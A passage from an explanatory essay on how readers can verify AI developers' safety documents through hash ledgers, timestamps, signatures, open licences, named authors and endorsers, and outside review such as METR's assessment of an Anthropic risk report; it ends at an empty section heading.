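Anthropic soon applied the idea on a much larger scale. Coopersmith (2026) alerted a public security mailing list to the company's new dashboard on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The dashboard includes a ledger of hashes for flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. These hashes are longer than the April ones (they use SHA3-512) and cover a standard record of each flaw, so readers cannot match them to the April hashes even when both concern the same flaw.

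Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the format in enough detail for outsiders to check an entry. Each record has its fields in sorted order, with no spaces between them, because a stray space would change the hash. The fields include a description of the flaw and the severity ratings at the time of hashing. If the outside security firm that reviewed the flaw later revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new one beside the original.

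The ledger also limits selective disclosure. With standalone commitments, a forecaster could commit to both "the bill will pass" and "the bill will fail", reveal only the correct prediction and appear to have known the outcome. Anthropic's rule is never to remove hashes from the ledger. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the hash and date stay visible with a line through them, so readers can count withdrawn entries, though they cannot find out what was in them.

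The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that the date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A match therefore proves that the revealed record is the one Anthropic hashed, but not that the hash existed on the stated date.

Commitments also do not enforce a timetable. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the ledger nearly three weeks after its launch. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he reported that ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day disclosure window without being revealed, and that another 168 would reach that point within a month. He also found the deadline unclear. The disclosure policy mentioned publication after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but it also mentioned a 45-day wait after a patch and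 allowed extensions. Anthropic had revealed many more flaws by November, and readers can check those records against their hashes. For the entries still hidden, readers depend on the company's account of when each window closes.

### Proving when a text existed

A hash contains no date, so the author needs some way to show when the hash existed. One simple way is to email it to a public mailing list, because subscribers and archives keep copies that the sender cannot change. The author can later use the email to show that the text existed by that day.

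A trusted timestamp is more formal. The author sends the hash, but not the text, to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the two together. Readers have to trust that the service set its clock correctly, protected its signing key and did not backdate the hash.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta of the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, describes a way to reduce the trust that a timestamping service requires. In one of its schemes, each new timestamp includes a hash that depends on the previous one. To insert a false entry into last year's sequence, the service would have to change every later timestamp, including those customers already hold. In 1995 Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, began printing a hash summarising its records in the *New York Times* every week, so changing past records without detection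 would also have required changing copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

OpenTimestamps, a free service that the software developer Peter Todd introduced in 2016, uses the public ledger of the cryptocurrency Bitcoin in a similar way. The service collects hashes from many users, hashes them together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one value remains. It puts that value in a Bitcoin transaction. Each user receives a small file containing the hashes needed to get from their own document to the final value, about twenty for a million documents. A reader repeats the calculation and checks the result against the Bitcoin ledger, which has thousands of copies around the world.

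A Bitcoin timestamp is accurate only to within a few hours, because the network allows some leeway in the time recorded for each block. More importantly, it proves only that the text existed by that time. The author might have written it years earlier or copied it from someone else.

### Signing a text

A digital signature links a text to the holder of a private key. The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Software hashes the document and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Readers can check the signature with the public key but cannot use that key to create new signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the familiar example of a browser checking that it has reached the authentic website.

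A signature posted beside a file protects it much better than a hash would, because an intruder who takes over the website can replace the file and the hash but cannot sign the new file without the private key. Readers still have to establish whose key it is, usually from a certificate in which another organisation vouches for the key's owner. A valid signature then shows that someone with access to the key, possibly a thief, signed the text, but not who wrote it.

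Signatures can also become unsafe over time. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer quantum-resistant standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards, so it is unclear whether they include signature schemes.

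At least one widely used signature scheme is already being phased out. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' keys that use ECDSA P-256. The change applies to website certificates and does not directly invalidate signed documents. But anyone who broke a signature scheme could forge an old key's signature on a new text and backdate the text.

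Newer schemes have weaknesses too. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find a better attack on HAWK, a candidate signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. The attack is still impractical, but *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the work needed to break the HAWK-512 version at no more than 2^108 steps, about a million times fewer than the target of 2^128.

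Hash functions look more durable, although the evidence is partly indirect. Cryptographers usually group them with symmetric ciphers, which encrypt and decrypt with the same key. Aumasson sees no threat to AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, because the best attack found with Claude reached only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128. More directly, Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that SHA-2, the hash family that preceded SHA-3, remained unbroken. A publisher who signs a document can therefore also timestamp the signed file in a hash-based ledger. If the signature scheme later fails, readers can still tell that the signature existed before the failure.

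### The chain of hashes in Git

Git identifies each commit, or saved change, by a hash of the state of the files, the author's name, the date, the message and the previous commit's identifier. If someone alters the third of ten commits, its identifier changes, and so do the identifiers of the seven later commits, because each is computed from the one before.

A reader who writes down just the latest identifier can therefore detect any later change to the history before it. This takes much less effort than keeping a full copy, though without a copy the reader cannot recover deleted text. The chain makes the dates more reliable only if someone independently timestamps an identifier.

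Git has traditionally used SHA-1, the hash function broken in 2017. Its developers responded by adding a check for that kind of attack and support for SHA-256, a stronger function. SHA-1's weakness matters most when the repository's owner might be the attacker, because an owner can prepare two different files with the same hash in advance.

### What a matching hash leaves open

ConductAtlas publishes hashes of the web pages it captures, but a changed hash is a poor indicator of how important the change was. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new hash for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on 5 September 2026. OpenAI had removed a "Loading…" label, and a link near the bottom of the page had turned into an error message about video. ConductAtlas found no change of substance, yet the new hash was completely different from the old one, as it would also have been if OpenAI had deleted half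 its commitments.

The page's hash could also stay the same when the framework changes. The page introduces the framework and links to the full text, which opens separately, so OpenAI could edit the full text without changing the page. ConductAtlas does not name the hash function in the entry. The 64-character values are the right length for SHA-256, but to check them, a reader would have to guess the function and obtain exactly the data that ConductAtlas hashed. Zhu's collection of safety frameworks identifies each document file by its hash, which is easier to check.

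Web archives commonly store a hash with each captured page, which helps them find damaged files and avoid keeping duplicates. Because the archive computes the hash itself, a match shows that the copy has not changed since it was hashed, not that the website ever displayed the page. The browser's signature check does not prove this either, because the browser and the website then protect their messages with a key they both hold, and whoever saved the page could have used that key to make up its contents. Matching copies from two unconnected archives are better evidence that the website displayed the page.

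Cryptographic proof is useful when a publisher denies having made a promise, or claims to have made a prediction before the event. It cannot show that a document is accurate, since a timestamp on a false risk estimate proves only that the estimate existed by that date. It also would not have helped in the dispute over the security footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, because everyone already agreed on the wording.

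### Signed provenance for PDFs and text

Some organisations want documents to include a record of their provenance. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A publisher attaches a signed record, called a manifest, that can state who made the file, with which software and whether they used AI. The manifest includes a hash of the content. Software can check that the content still matches the hash, that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate comes from a recognised issuer, but not whether the signer's statements are true.

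In a PDF, the manifest is an embedded file. For plain text, the standard's method encodes the manifest in invisible characters, which are easy to lose when someone pastes the text into another program and which anyone can delete on purpose. A forger can also remove the manifest from a PDF and circulate an altered document without one.

C2PA has spread mainly through images and video, with support from camera makers, photo editors and AI image generators. Support for documents has lagged, and in 2025 the main open-source C2PA software could read manifests in PDFs but not add them. A publisher who wants to sign a system card can instead use the PDF format's own signature feature, which is older and better supported. The US Government Publishing Office has used it for official documents since 2008. So few text documents have C2PA manifests that the lack of one is hardly a reason to doubt a system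 card.

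## The case for open licences

A reader can use a hash to check that a copy of a document is faithful, but only if somebody has kept a copy and is free to share it. Supporters of open licences want publishers to give that permission in advance. If anyone may copy a safety framework, critics and libraries can keep and share copies that the publisher does not control. Those copies would survive even if the publisher removed the text from its own website, and anyone who suspected an unannounced edit could compare the new file with an old one.

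An open licence also lets a critic publish a whole framework with comments beside each promise, a volunteer translate it, and another developer adapt the wording for its own policy. OpenAI makes a related case for its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says it released the text openly because the Spec is a tool for transparency and accountability that gives people a stable reference point for criticism.

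### What the main choices allow

In most countries, copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text. A document without a licence is therefore "all rights reserved", whether or not it carries those words. The IETF Trust, which manages rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force's technical documents, warns that putting a text on the web does not place it in the public domain.

Authors who want to allow wider use of their work often choose a standard text from Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes licences anyone can use. CC BY allows almost any use that credits the author. CC BY-ND, where ND stands for "no derivatives", allows people to share copies but not altered versions. With CC0, the author gives up copyright as far as the law permits.

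| Terms | Sharing exact copies | Sharing altered copies and translations | Credit | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rights reserved | With permission or under a legal exception | With permission or under a legal exception | Depends on the permission or exception | Depends on the permission or exception |
| CC BY | Allowed | Allowed | Required | Required |
| CC BY-ND | Allowed | Not allowed | Required | Required, for example after a change of format |
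| CC0 | Allowed | Allowed | Not required | Not required |

An author cannot revoke any of the three Creative Commons grants. A publisher that has used CC BY may stop distributing the text or offer it on different terms, but everyone else can keep sharing it under the original ones. Irrevocability is the part of the licence that best supports the argument about withdrawal. If the versions of the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic withdrew carried an open licence, any reader who had saved a copy could repost it without asking permission, but the licence would not help readers who had not saved one.

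### What CC BY requires of people who copy

*Attribution 4.0 International*, the legal text of Creative Commons' CC BY licence, sets conditions for anyone who shares the work. They must keep the author's name, the copyright notice, the references to the licence and its disclaimer, and a link to the original where practicable, if the publisher supplied them. They must also say if they changed the text and keep any record of earlier changes. A link to a page with the required details may be enough. Anyone who breaks the conditions automatically loses the right to use the work, but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

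CC BY requires only an indication that a work was modified, although Creative Commons (2020) recommends the licence for research papers partly because later readers can see what someone modified. In the guidance published alongside its licences, Creative Commons encourages people to respect an author's request to mark or describe every change, but does not oblige them to. Someone who deleted half the commitments from a safety framework could probably comply by writing "modified from the original" at the top, with the credit and a link. Readers would know to look for the original, but would have to find the deletions themselves.

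CC BY does not give anyone permission to claim or imply that the author sponsors them, endorses them or has granted them official status. A think tank could publish an improved version of a company's CC BY framework, but the licence would not entitle it to present that version as approved by the company. An author who dislikes an adaptation can ask for the credit to be removed, and the person sharing the adaptation must comply as far as practicable.

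The credit line itself can be disputed. *Defending the W3C's Publication of the RSS Specification*, by Cadenhead, describes a quarrel over the technical description of RSS, a web feed format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, republishes the text under a Creative Commons licence similar to CC BY and credits the RSS Advisory Board, as the board prefers. Dave Winer, who helped create RSS, complained that the W3C was violating his copyright. Cadenhead, the board's chairman, replied that the W3C was following the licence. But a licence covers only rights its grantor has, so following its terms cannot settle who owns the text. Readers of any openly licensed document likewise rely on the publisher's word about who wrote it.

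### Why CC0 drops credit and change notices

An author who uses CC BY keeps the copyright and lets others use the work on certain conditions, while one who uses CC0 waives the copyright and can no longer set conditions. Creative Commons says in the waiver that its purpose is to create a stock of works that people can build on "without fear of later claims of infringement". CC0 is convenient for someone who merges passages from dozens of policies into a template or dataset, because they don't have to include dozens of credit lines and change notices.

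Authors who choose CC0 may still want credit. Creative Commons (2015) explained that it uses CC0 for its own materials and appreciates acknowledgement, but leaves this to courtesy and good practice. UC Davis Library's *CC0 and Data Citation* argues that researchers cite datasets because of ethical norms, not because a licence obliges them to, so authors who use CC0 usually lose little credit. This argument is convincing for academics, who have reputations to protect, but less so for an anonymous website that reposts a company's policy.

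CC0 also gives authors less protection against false claims of endorsement. In its plain-language summary, Creative Commons asks people who cite a work not to imply that the author endorses them, but the waiver itself has no such clause. The waiver doesn't affect trademarks, so a company could still object to a copy that misused its name or logo.

### Why some standards bodies forbid altered copies

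W3C's *Document license* (2023) lets anyone copy a web standard for any purpose if they include a link to the original, the copyright notice and the document's official status. They may not publish an altered version as a technical specification. W3C says in *Intellectual rights* that it wants to prevent confusion about the source and status of its work. Readers may store comments separately and link them to the text, but need permission to distribute a copy with comments inserted. Translators must state that the English version is authoritative, and W3C can withdraw permission if a translation causes confusion.

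The IETF has a similar policy. *Advice to the Trustees of the IETF Trust* (Halpern, 2020) supports copying IETF documents in full because this spreads the material "without risking loss of context or meaning". Programmers may alter the code in the documents, but the IETF had reached no consensus on letting people alter the text. According to the IETF Trust, the IETF has historically wanted to keep control of changes to its specifications.

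W3C is strict partly for practical reasons. If two companies build web browsers from different versions of a standard, the same page may work in one and fail in the other. In a debate over the HTML 5 standard, summarised in W3C's *FAQ Supplement Regarding License for HTML 5 Specifications* (2010), some participants therefore wanted to keep each standard as a "stable, global reference point". Others thought the freedom to start a rival version would encourage cooperation, and that people needed a way to continue the work if W3C neglected it. W3C's ban had also not stopped the international standards body ISO and others from producing their own versions without permission. In 2015 W3C relaxed its terms to allow adaptations for other purposes, but kept the ban on rival specifications.

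For a safety framework, confusion about which text is official matters far more than compatibility, because only the company's own text is its promise and no product has to work with it. A journalist working from an altered copy could accuse a developer of breaking a commitment it never made. Creative Commons opposes CC BY-ND for research papers because it blocks translations and adapted charts, but notes that people use such licences for official documents that nobody is meant to change in substance. That description fits a safety framework well, but not a template written for other developers, who need to alter it.

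Both sides of this argument can cite the Budapest Open Access Initiative, the founding statement of the movement for free access to research. Creative Commons says that articles under NoDerivatives (ND) licences don't meet the Initiative's definition of open access. But a reader commenting on Anderson's *Confused and Ambivalent* (2025) quotes its passage giving authors "control over the integrity of their work".

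Even CC BY-ND offers limited protection against misleading copies, because it allows people to share parts of a work. If version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been published under CC BY-ND, someone could have shared its main commitments word for word without the footnote on reducing safeguards and still complied with the ban on altered copies.

### The licences on AI developers' documents

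Two of the best-known documents on how AI models should behave are under CC0. OpenAI applied it to the Model Spec in February 2025 so that developers and researchers could adapt the text in their own work (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The company also set up a public GitHub repository, which it says holds the Spec's editable source and every version released since 12 February 2025. This archive leaves out the first version, from May 2024. OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post for every update, which makes the archive more useful for following changes.

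CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, hosts an unofficial copy of the Model Spec that combines English text with a Chinese translation. The document's CC0 licence allows this without permission, whereas CC BY-ND would have prohibited it. But CC0 does not require translators to name the version they used or warn of possible errors, so readers could attribute a mistranslated or outdated rule to OpenAI.

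Anthropic released its constitution for Claude under CC0 in January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants its models to have. Anthropic names the main contributors and states that the preface and acknowledgements are not part of the official text. CC0 allows anyone to repost the constitution without the names, or with the preface merged into the main text. Such a copy would not affect how Anthropic trains Claude, but it could mislead people about what the company intends.

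Safety frameworks are harder to reuse with confidence. Zhu released the data from the study of framework revisions under CC BY and the code under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. Another scholar can therefore correct the data and republish it with credit and a note of the changes. The developers' documents remained under their owners' terms, because a researcher cannot license other people's work. Anyone publishing an annotated edition of all the frameworks has to check up to twelve sets of terms, one for each developer, or rely on exceptions to copyright.

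Zhu still compared the frameworks and measured how well developers had disclosed their changes. The gaps in the collection came from missing files. An open licence might have encouraged more people to keep copies, but a publisher can keep old versions available by leaving them online.

### How much a licence adds

Critics can usually quote a document even if it has no licence. The IETF Trust explains that fair use in the United States allows limited use for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Creative Commons licences leave such rights intact. The Trust still prefers express permission, because courts have often interpreted fair use narrowly and the rules differ between countries. A licence is therefore most useful to people who want to republish a whole document, translate it or build on it, especially if they cannot afford a lawyer.

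An open licence is not evidence that a document is accurate. Under CC BY, the author offers the work "as-is" and gives no warranty of accuracy or freedom from errors, "whether or not known or discoverable". CC0 has a similar disclaimer. Adding either is free and takes one sentence, so the publisher of a careless risk report can easily do it too.

A publisher that grants an irrevocable licence gives up one legal means of stopping others from circulating old copies, which could deter a publisher that expects to want a text forgotten. Choosing an open licence might therefore be weak evidence that a publisher is willing to have its past promises examined. Many authors probably don't choose a licence for this reason. The title of Anderson's article describes scholarly authors as confused and ambivalent about Creative Commons licences, and readers can infer little from a choice that the author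 may not have understood.

Licence conditions also do little against deliberate forgery. Someone willing to invent test results and put a company's logo on them is unlikely to add the notice of changes that CC BY requires, or to be deterred by CC BY-ND.

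## The case for relying on authors and endorsers

A forged safety report is harder to pass off if readers can ask its supposed author about it. Supporters of relying on authors and endorsers think these people can do much more than expose fakes. A report's author knows how carefully the team ran a test and which results it left out. An expert who read the draft knows whether its argument withstood qualified criticism. Readers can't get this information from a version number, a hash or a licence, but they can ask the author or the expert, whose reputation suffers if the answer turns out to be false.

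The argument works only if authors have something to lose. Let G stand for what an author would gain by misleading readers, L for what the author would lose if they found out, and p for the probability that they find out. Misleading them is a bad bet when

p × L > G

A well-known researcher has a lot to lose by being caught in a false claim, so the name is some evidence that a document is sound. But the chance of being caught matters just as much. A mathematician who publishes a false proof will probably be caught, while an employee who overstates the results of a confidential safety test may never be, because outsiders cannot repeat the test. A good reputation is therefore weakest as evidence for the claims that readers are least able to check.

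### Who can answer for a text

According to Bjerre (2026) in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, an author is the person who can answer for a text, and need not be its sole origin. By that standard, a named individual is the most useful kind of author, because readers can contact that person and look up their earlier work, employer and funders. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new arXiv paper in two branches of mathematics over five days in September 2026 to check for a statement on AI use. He also set out to contact some of the authors about their duty to report their methods, which he could not have done without their names.

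A company has more money at stake than any employee, and sometimes legal liability too. California, for example, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But a corporate byline doesn't show which expert believed a risk estimate, or whether anyone on the team objected. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve its risk reports.

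Authors can build a reputation under a pseudonym as well. The essayist Gwern has written about AI under that name for more than a decade, so readers can compare old predictions with what happened. Such an author could lose the audience built up under the name. However, readers cannot check a pseudonymous author's employer or investments, and the author can drop a damaged name and start again. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science research, accepts pseudonyms if it receives accurate contact details, according to the rules reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. With those details, the ACM can hold the author to account even if readers can't.

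An unknown author has little reputation to lose, and readers will find it hard to tell a newcomer using a real name from an invented person. Since every expert was once unknown, this gives readers little reason to think the text is wrong, but it does justify examining it more closely.

### What an ORCID identifier shows

Many researchers put an ORCID identifier beside their name. This 16-digit number distinguishes them from others with the same name, and anyone can register for one without showing proof of identity. Researchers can add their own jobs, degrees and publications, and ORCID (2022) marks such entries as self-asserted. Universities, publishers and funders can also add entries with the researcher's permission, and ORCID calls these "trust markers". A job that a university added is much better evidence of employment than one the researcher added.

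ORCID also lets researchers display a verified institutional email domain. The domain shows a link with the institution but not the researcher's position there, since a student and a professor may have the same one. The record can be incomplete because researchers can hide or remove information at any time.

A staff page on a university's website is good evidence that someone works there, because the university controls the page, although such pages go out of date. Neither a staff page nor an author identifier proves that the person wrote a particular document, since a forger can cite a real professor's page and identifier. Readers can check by looking for the document on the professor's own list of publications or by emailing the professor.

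### A company's policy and an employee's opinion

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy under the company's name, ending its unilateral commitment to pause. The same day, Holden Karnofsky, who had led the work on the new version, published a more detailed defence of it and said the views were his own, not Anthropic's.

Readers can hold Anthropic to the policy but not to Karnofsky's interpretation of it, because the company could adopt a different one without breaking any promise. They can hold Karnofsky to his own account of events and to his predictions. He wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He admitted that the original proposal for such policies, which he had developed with METR in 2023, overestimated how much the world would learn about the risks from tests of AI capabilities. He also predicted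 that no leading AI company would slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy of this sort, and readers will know he was wrong if one does.

The post also bears on the dispute over the footnote in version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Karnofsky described confusion about the standard's aim. Some people thought Anthropic was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard excluded such insiders, and he believed the company probably met that lower bar. Critics had wanted this kind of information nine months earlier, and a redline couldn't have provided it. However, the post doesn't establish whether Anthropic complied with the old wording.

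### When AI helps to write the text

A named author may have had a lot of help from AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures don't count preprints whose authors used AI without acknowledging it.

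A bare statement that the author used AI is not much help to readers. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures, and his own is a good model. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, and he wrote all the text himself. From this, a sceptical reader would know to check the precedents and references first.

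Publishers cannot easily verify such statements, so some look for signs of carelessness. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv authors now risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as a citation to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale. The rule raises L, the author's possible loss, but p stays low for anyone who deletes the obvious traces.

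In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators instead set a standard of effort. Authors who write with AI should spend at least a minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they cannot verify or do not understand. A 2,000-word post should therefore take at least 40 minutes, but no one else can confirm that the author spent that long.

### Companies and models as authors

In May 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared it to a paper on the Higgs boson that has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line but lists nearly three thousand names at the end. He thought that if OpenAI published the paper, it should also list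 everyone who had worked on the model and provide a person to contact.

Most publishers do not accept AI tools as authors. Fortnow quotes the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for publishers, which explains that tools cannot take responsibility for the work. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's post pointed out that Anthropic nevertheless named its model Claude as the author of its own disproof.

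The Leiden Declaration (2026), a statement by mathematicians on AI in their field, says that credit and responsibility both belong to humans. OpenAI disagreed about the credit. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what the system had contributed and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. One of the Declaration's authors called this position "extremely political", according to the blog Silicon Reckoner. The blog also notes that the ACM requires identifiable human authors and does not permit collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish in ACM journals. One commenter wanted the ACM to allow an AI as co-author, since the human author has to answer for the whole paper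 anyway.

Both sides accept that someone other than the model must be responsible for mistakes. They disagree mainly about credit, which matters a lot to mathematicians but much less to a reader deciding whether to believe a document. An author line could state who or what produced the text and, separately, who is responsible for it.

Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than AI safety reports. OpenAI's model translated each of its ten arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so readers have little need to trust the author. No program can check a risk report that way, so if a model drafted one, readers would need a person who had compared the draft with the test results and was willing to defend it.

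### What endorsers have read

An endorser puts a second reputation behind a text, but often knows much less about it than the author does.

| Form of support | What the person has probably read | What the person vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | All of it, if it is short | Agreement with its main demand |
| Being thanked by the authors | A draft, one section or nothing | Usually nothing |
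| Serving on an advisory panel | Drafts, or the parts in their field | That they gave advice |
| Voting on a forum | Anything from the title to the full text | That the post deserves attention |
| Vouching for an arXiv submitter | The paper at a glance, or nothing if they know the author | That the submitter belongs in the field |

A signature is worthless if someone else added it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The early list of signatories included Xi Jinping, China's leader, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said he had not signed the letter and disagreed with it. The institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up on checking them.

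The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page shows a mark beside most names. Of the first hundred names, 76 have an ORCID mark, 19 have "verified email", one has just "verified", and four have no mark. The page doesn't explain what the organisers checked in each case. One person with an ORCID mark appears only as "Charlie", of the University of Queensland. The marks probably make it harder to sign as somebody famous, but a reader who wants to count experts would have to look up the signatories.

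Readers can also infer more from a signature when the document is short. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks in about thirty words for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Anyone who signed it has almost certainly read it all. The Leiden Declaration makes more than twenty recommendations, from disclosing software tools to regulating the AI industry, and a signatory may care about only a few. Some people did read it closely, and Silicon Reckoner mentions several mathematicians who declined to sign because they thought an AI system that generated a valid proof should sometimes count as its author.

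Acknowledgements are easier to misread. Williams and Freund, for instance, thank eight people, but readers can't tell whether any of them agreed with the analysis. The ACM wants authors to state what each person did. A note that someone had checked the statistics would be far more informative than a famous name in a list.

Members of an advisory panel can be mistaken for co-authors. The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on 96 experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. Readers therefore can't quote a panel member as agreeing with a given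 sentence, but they can reasonably assume that many experts had a chance to object to it, which makes a gross error less likely.

Forum votes come from people who may have read very little. On LessWrong, votes from users with high karma scores can count for more than those from newcomers. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, so people can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Posts have only the general score, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of accuracy. LessWrong also holds a yearly review in which users reassess posts at least a year old. A high place in that review is better evidence than a high score on the first day, because readers have had time to find mistakes.

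Only members can post directly to the AI Alignment Forum, which keeps a separate score based on their votes. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where everyone else can comment. Members are more likely than the average visitor to spot a technical error, but nobody assigns them to look for one.

### Vouching for an arXiv submitter

arXiv, which became independent of Cornell University in July 2026, receives an average of 24,000 submissions a month and has a staff of nearly 30. The number is growing, partly because of AI-written papers, according to Physics Today. The site asks established authors to vouch for people submitting to a subject area for the first time, which costs much less than peer review.

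The newcomer sends a request to an endorser, who must have posted a certain number of papers in the area between three months and five years earlier. arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject. It does not expect them to read the paper in detail or verify that it is correct. One endorsement is enough. arXiv keeps the endorser's name private, so readers cannot consider the endorser's reputation, and endorsing a bad paper does not put that reputation at risk in public. However, arXiv can suspend someone's right to endorse.

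Until January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv could qualify with an email address from a reputable institution, Jones (2026) reported. Since 21 January, they have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. The astronomer Ralph Wijers told Jones that arXiv was trying to curb a growing number of fraudulent submissions. Mathematicians may still qualify automatically if they have both an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted (*Math Endorsement*). AI policy papers may need more than an endorsement, because arXiv also wants position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first (*Attention Authors*).

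Some endorsers do more than arXiv asks. Monperrus, for example, requires the full draft, skims it and runs an automated AI review to catch papers that are clearly not ready. Another endorser might approve a friend's paper unread, and the two papers would look the same on arXiv.

### Interests, friends and famous names

The people who know most about a safety document often have a stake in it. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Supporters of relying on authors argue that a name at least lets readers find these connections and allow for them. Readers can also give more weight to statements that go against the author's interest. Karnofsky's admission that people disagreed about the goal of a security standard is more convincing than his praise for the new policy, because a loyal employee had little reason to make it up.

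Endorsers may also share friends, employers and funders, in which case several endorsements can add little to the first. Suppose a document has a 20% chance of being sound, and each endorser is three times as likely to support a sound document as an unsound one. If three endorsers judge it independently, the odds go from 1:4 to 27:4, or an 87% chance that it is sound. If two of them follow the first, the odds are only 3:4, or 43%. AI safety is a small field, and Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies before he joined Anthropic. Support from a critic or a competitor is therefore especially valuable.

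Experts also defer to prestige. Huber and colleagues tested this in *Nobel and Novice* (2022) by sending referees the same finance paper under different names. Of the referees who saw only the name of the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only his little-known co-author's name. A laureate's track record is real evidence, but the referees had the whole paper in front of them, so they should not have needed to rely on the name so heavily.

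Newcomers bear much of the burden. In the *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher complains that arXiv's endorsement rule puts some people at a structural disadvantage, and proposes a provisional route with internal review. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". arXiv tells people without an endorsement that they can publish on their own websites or submit to journals. They can, but a personal website brings far fewer readers, and a journal may take months.

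The provisional route would be fairer, but arXiv would need staff to review the submissions, and it introduced the stricter rule because it was already getting too many bad ones. Forums are a partial solution. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum wanted it to bring in new researchers as well as serve established ones, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Someone without contacts can post on LessWrong, answer criticism there, and then ask a reader who publishes on arXiv to vouch for them.

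## The case for requiring outside review

People who want outside review think the other signals don't show whether a document's claims are true. An endorser can vouch for a paper without reading it, and an honest author can still be wrong. Redlines, hashes and licences concern the text, but the accuracy of a risk estimate depends on the tests behind it, and whether a company kept a promise depends on what its staff did. They conclude that someone independent has to examine that evidence and tell readers what it shows.

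METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which a reader with only the company's summary could not have noticed. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

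### arXiv's rule for surveys and position papers

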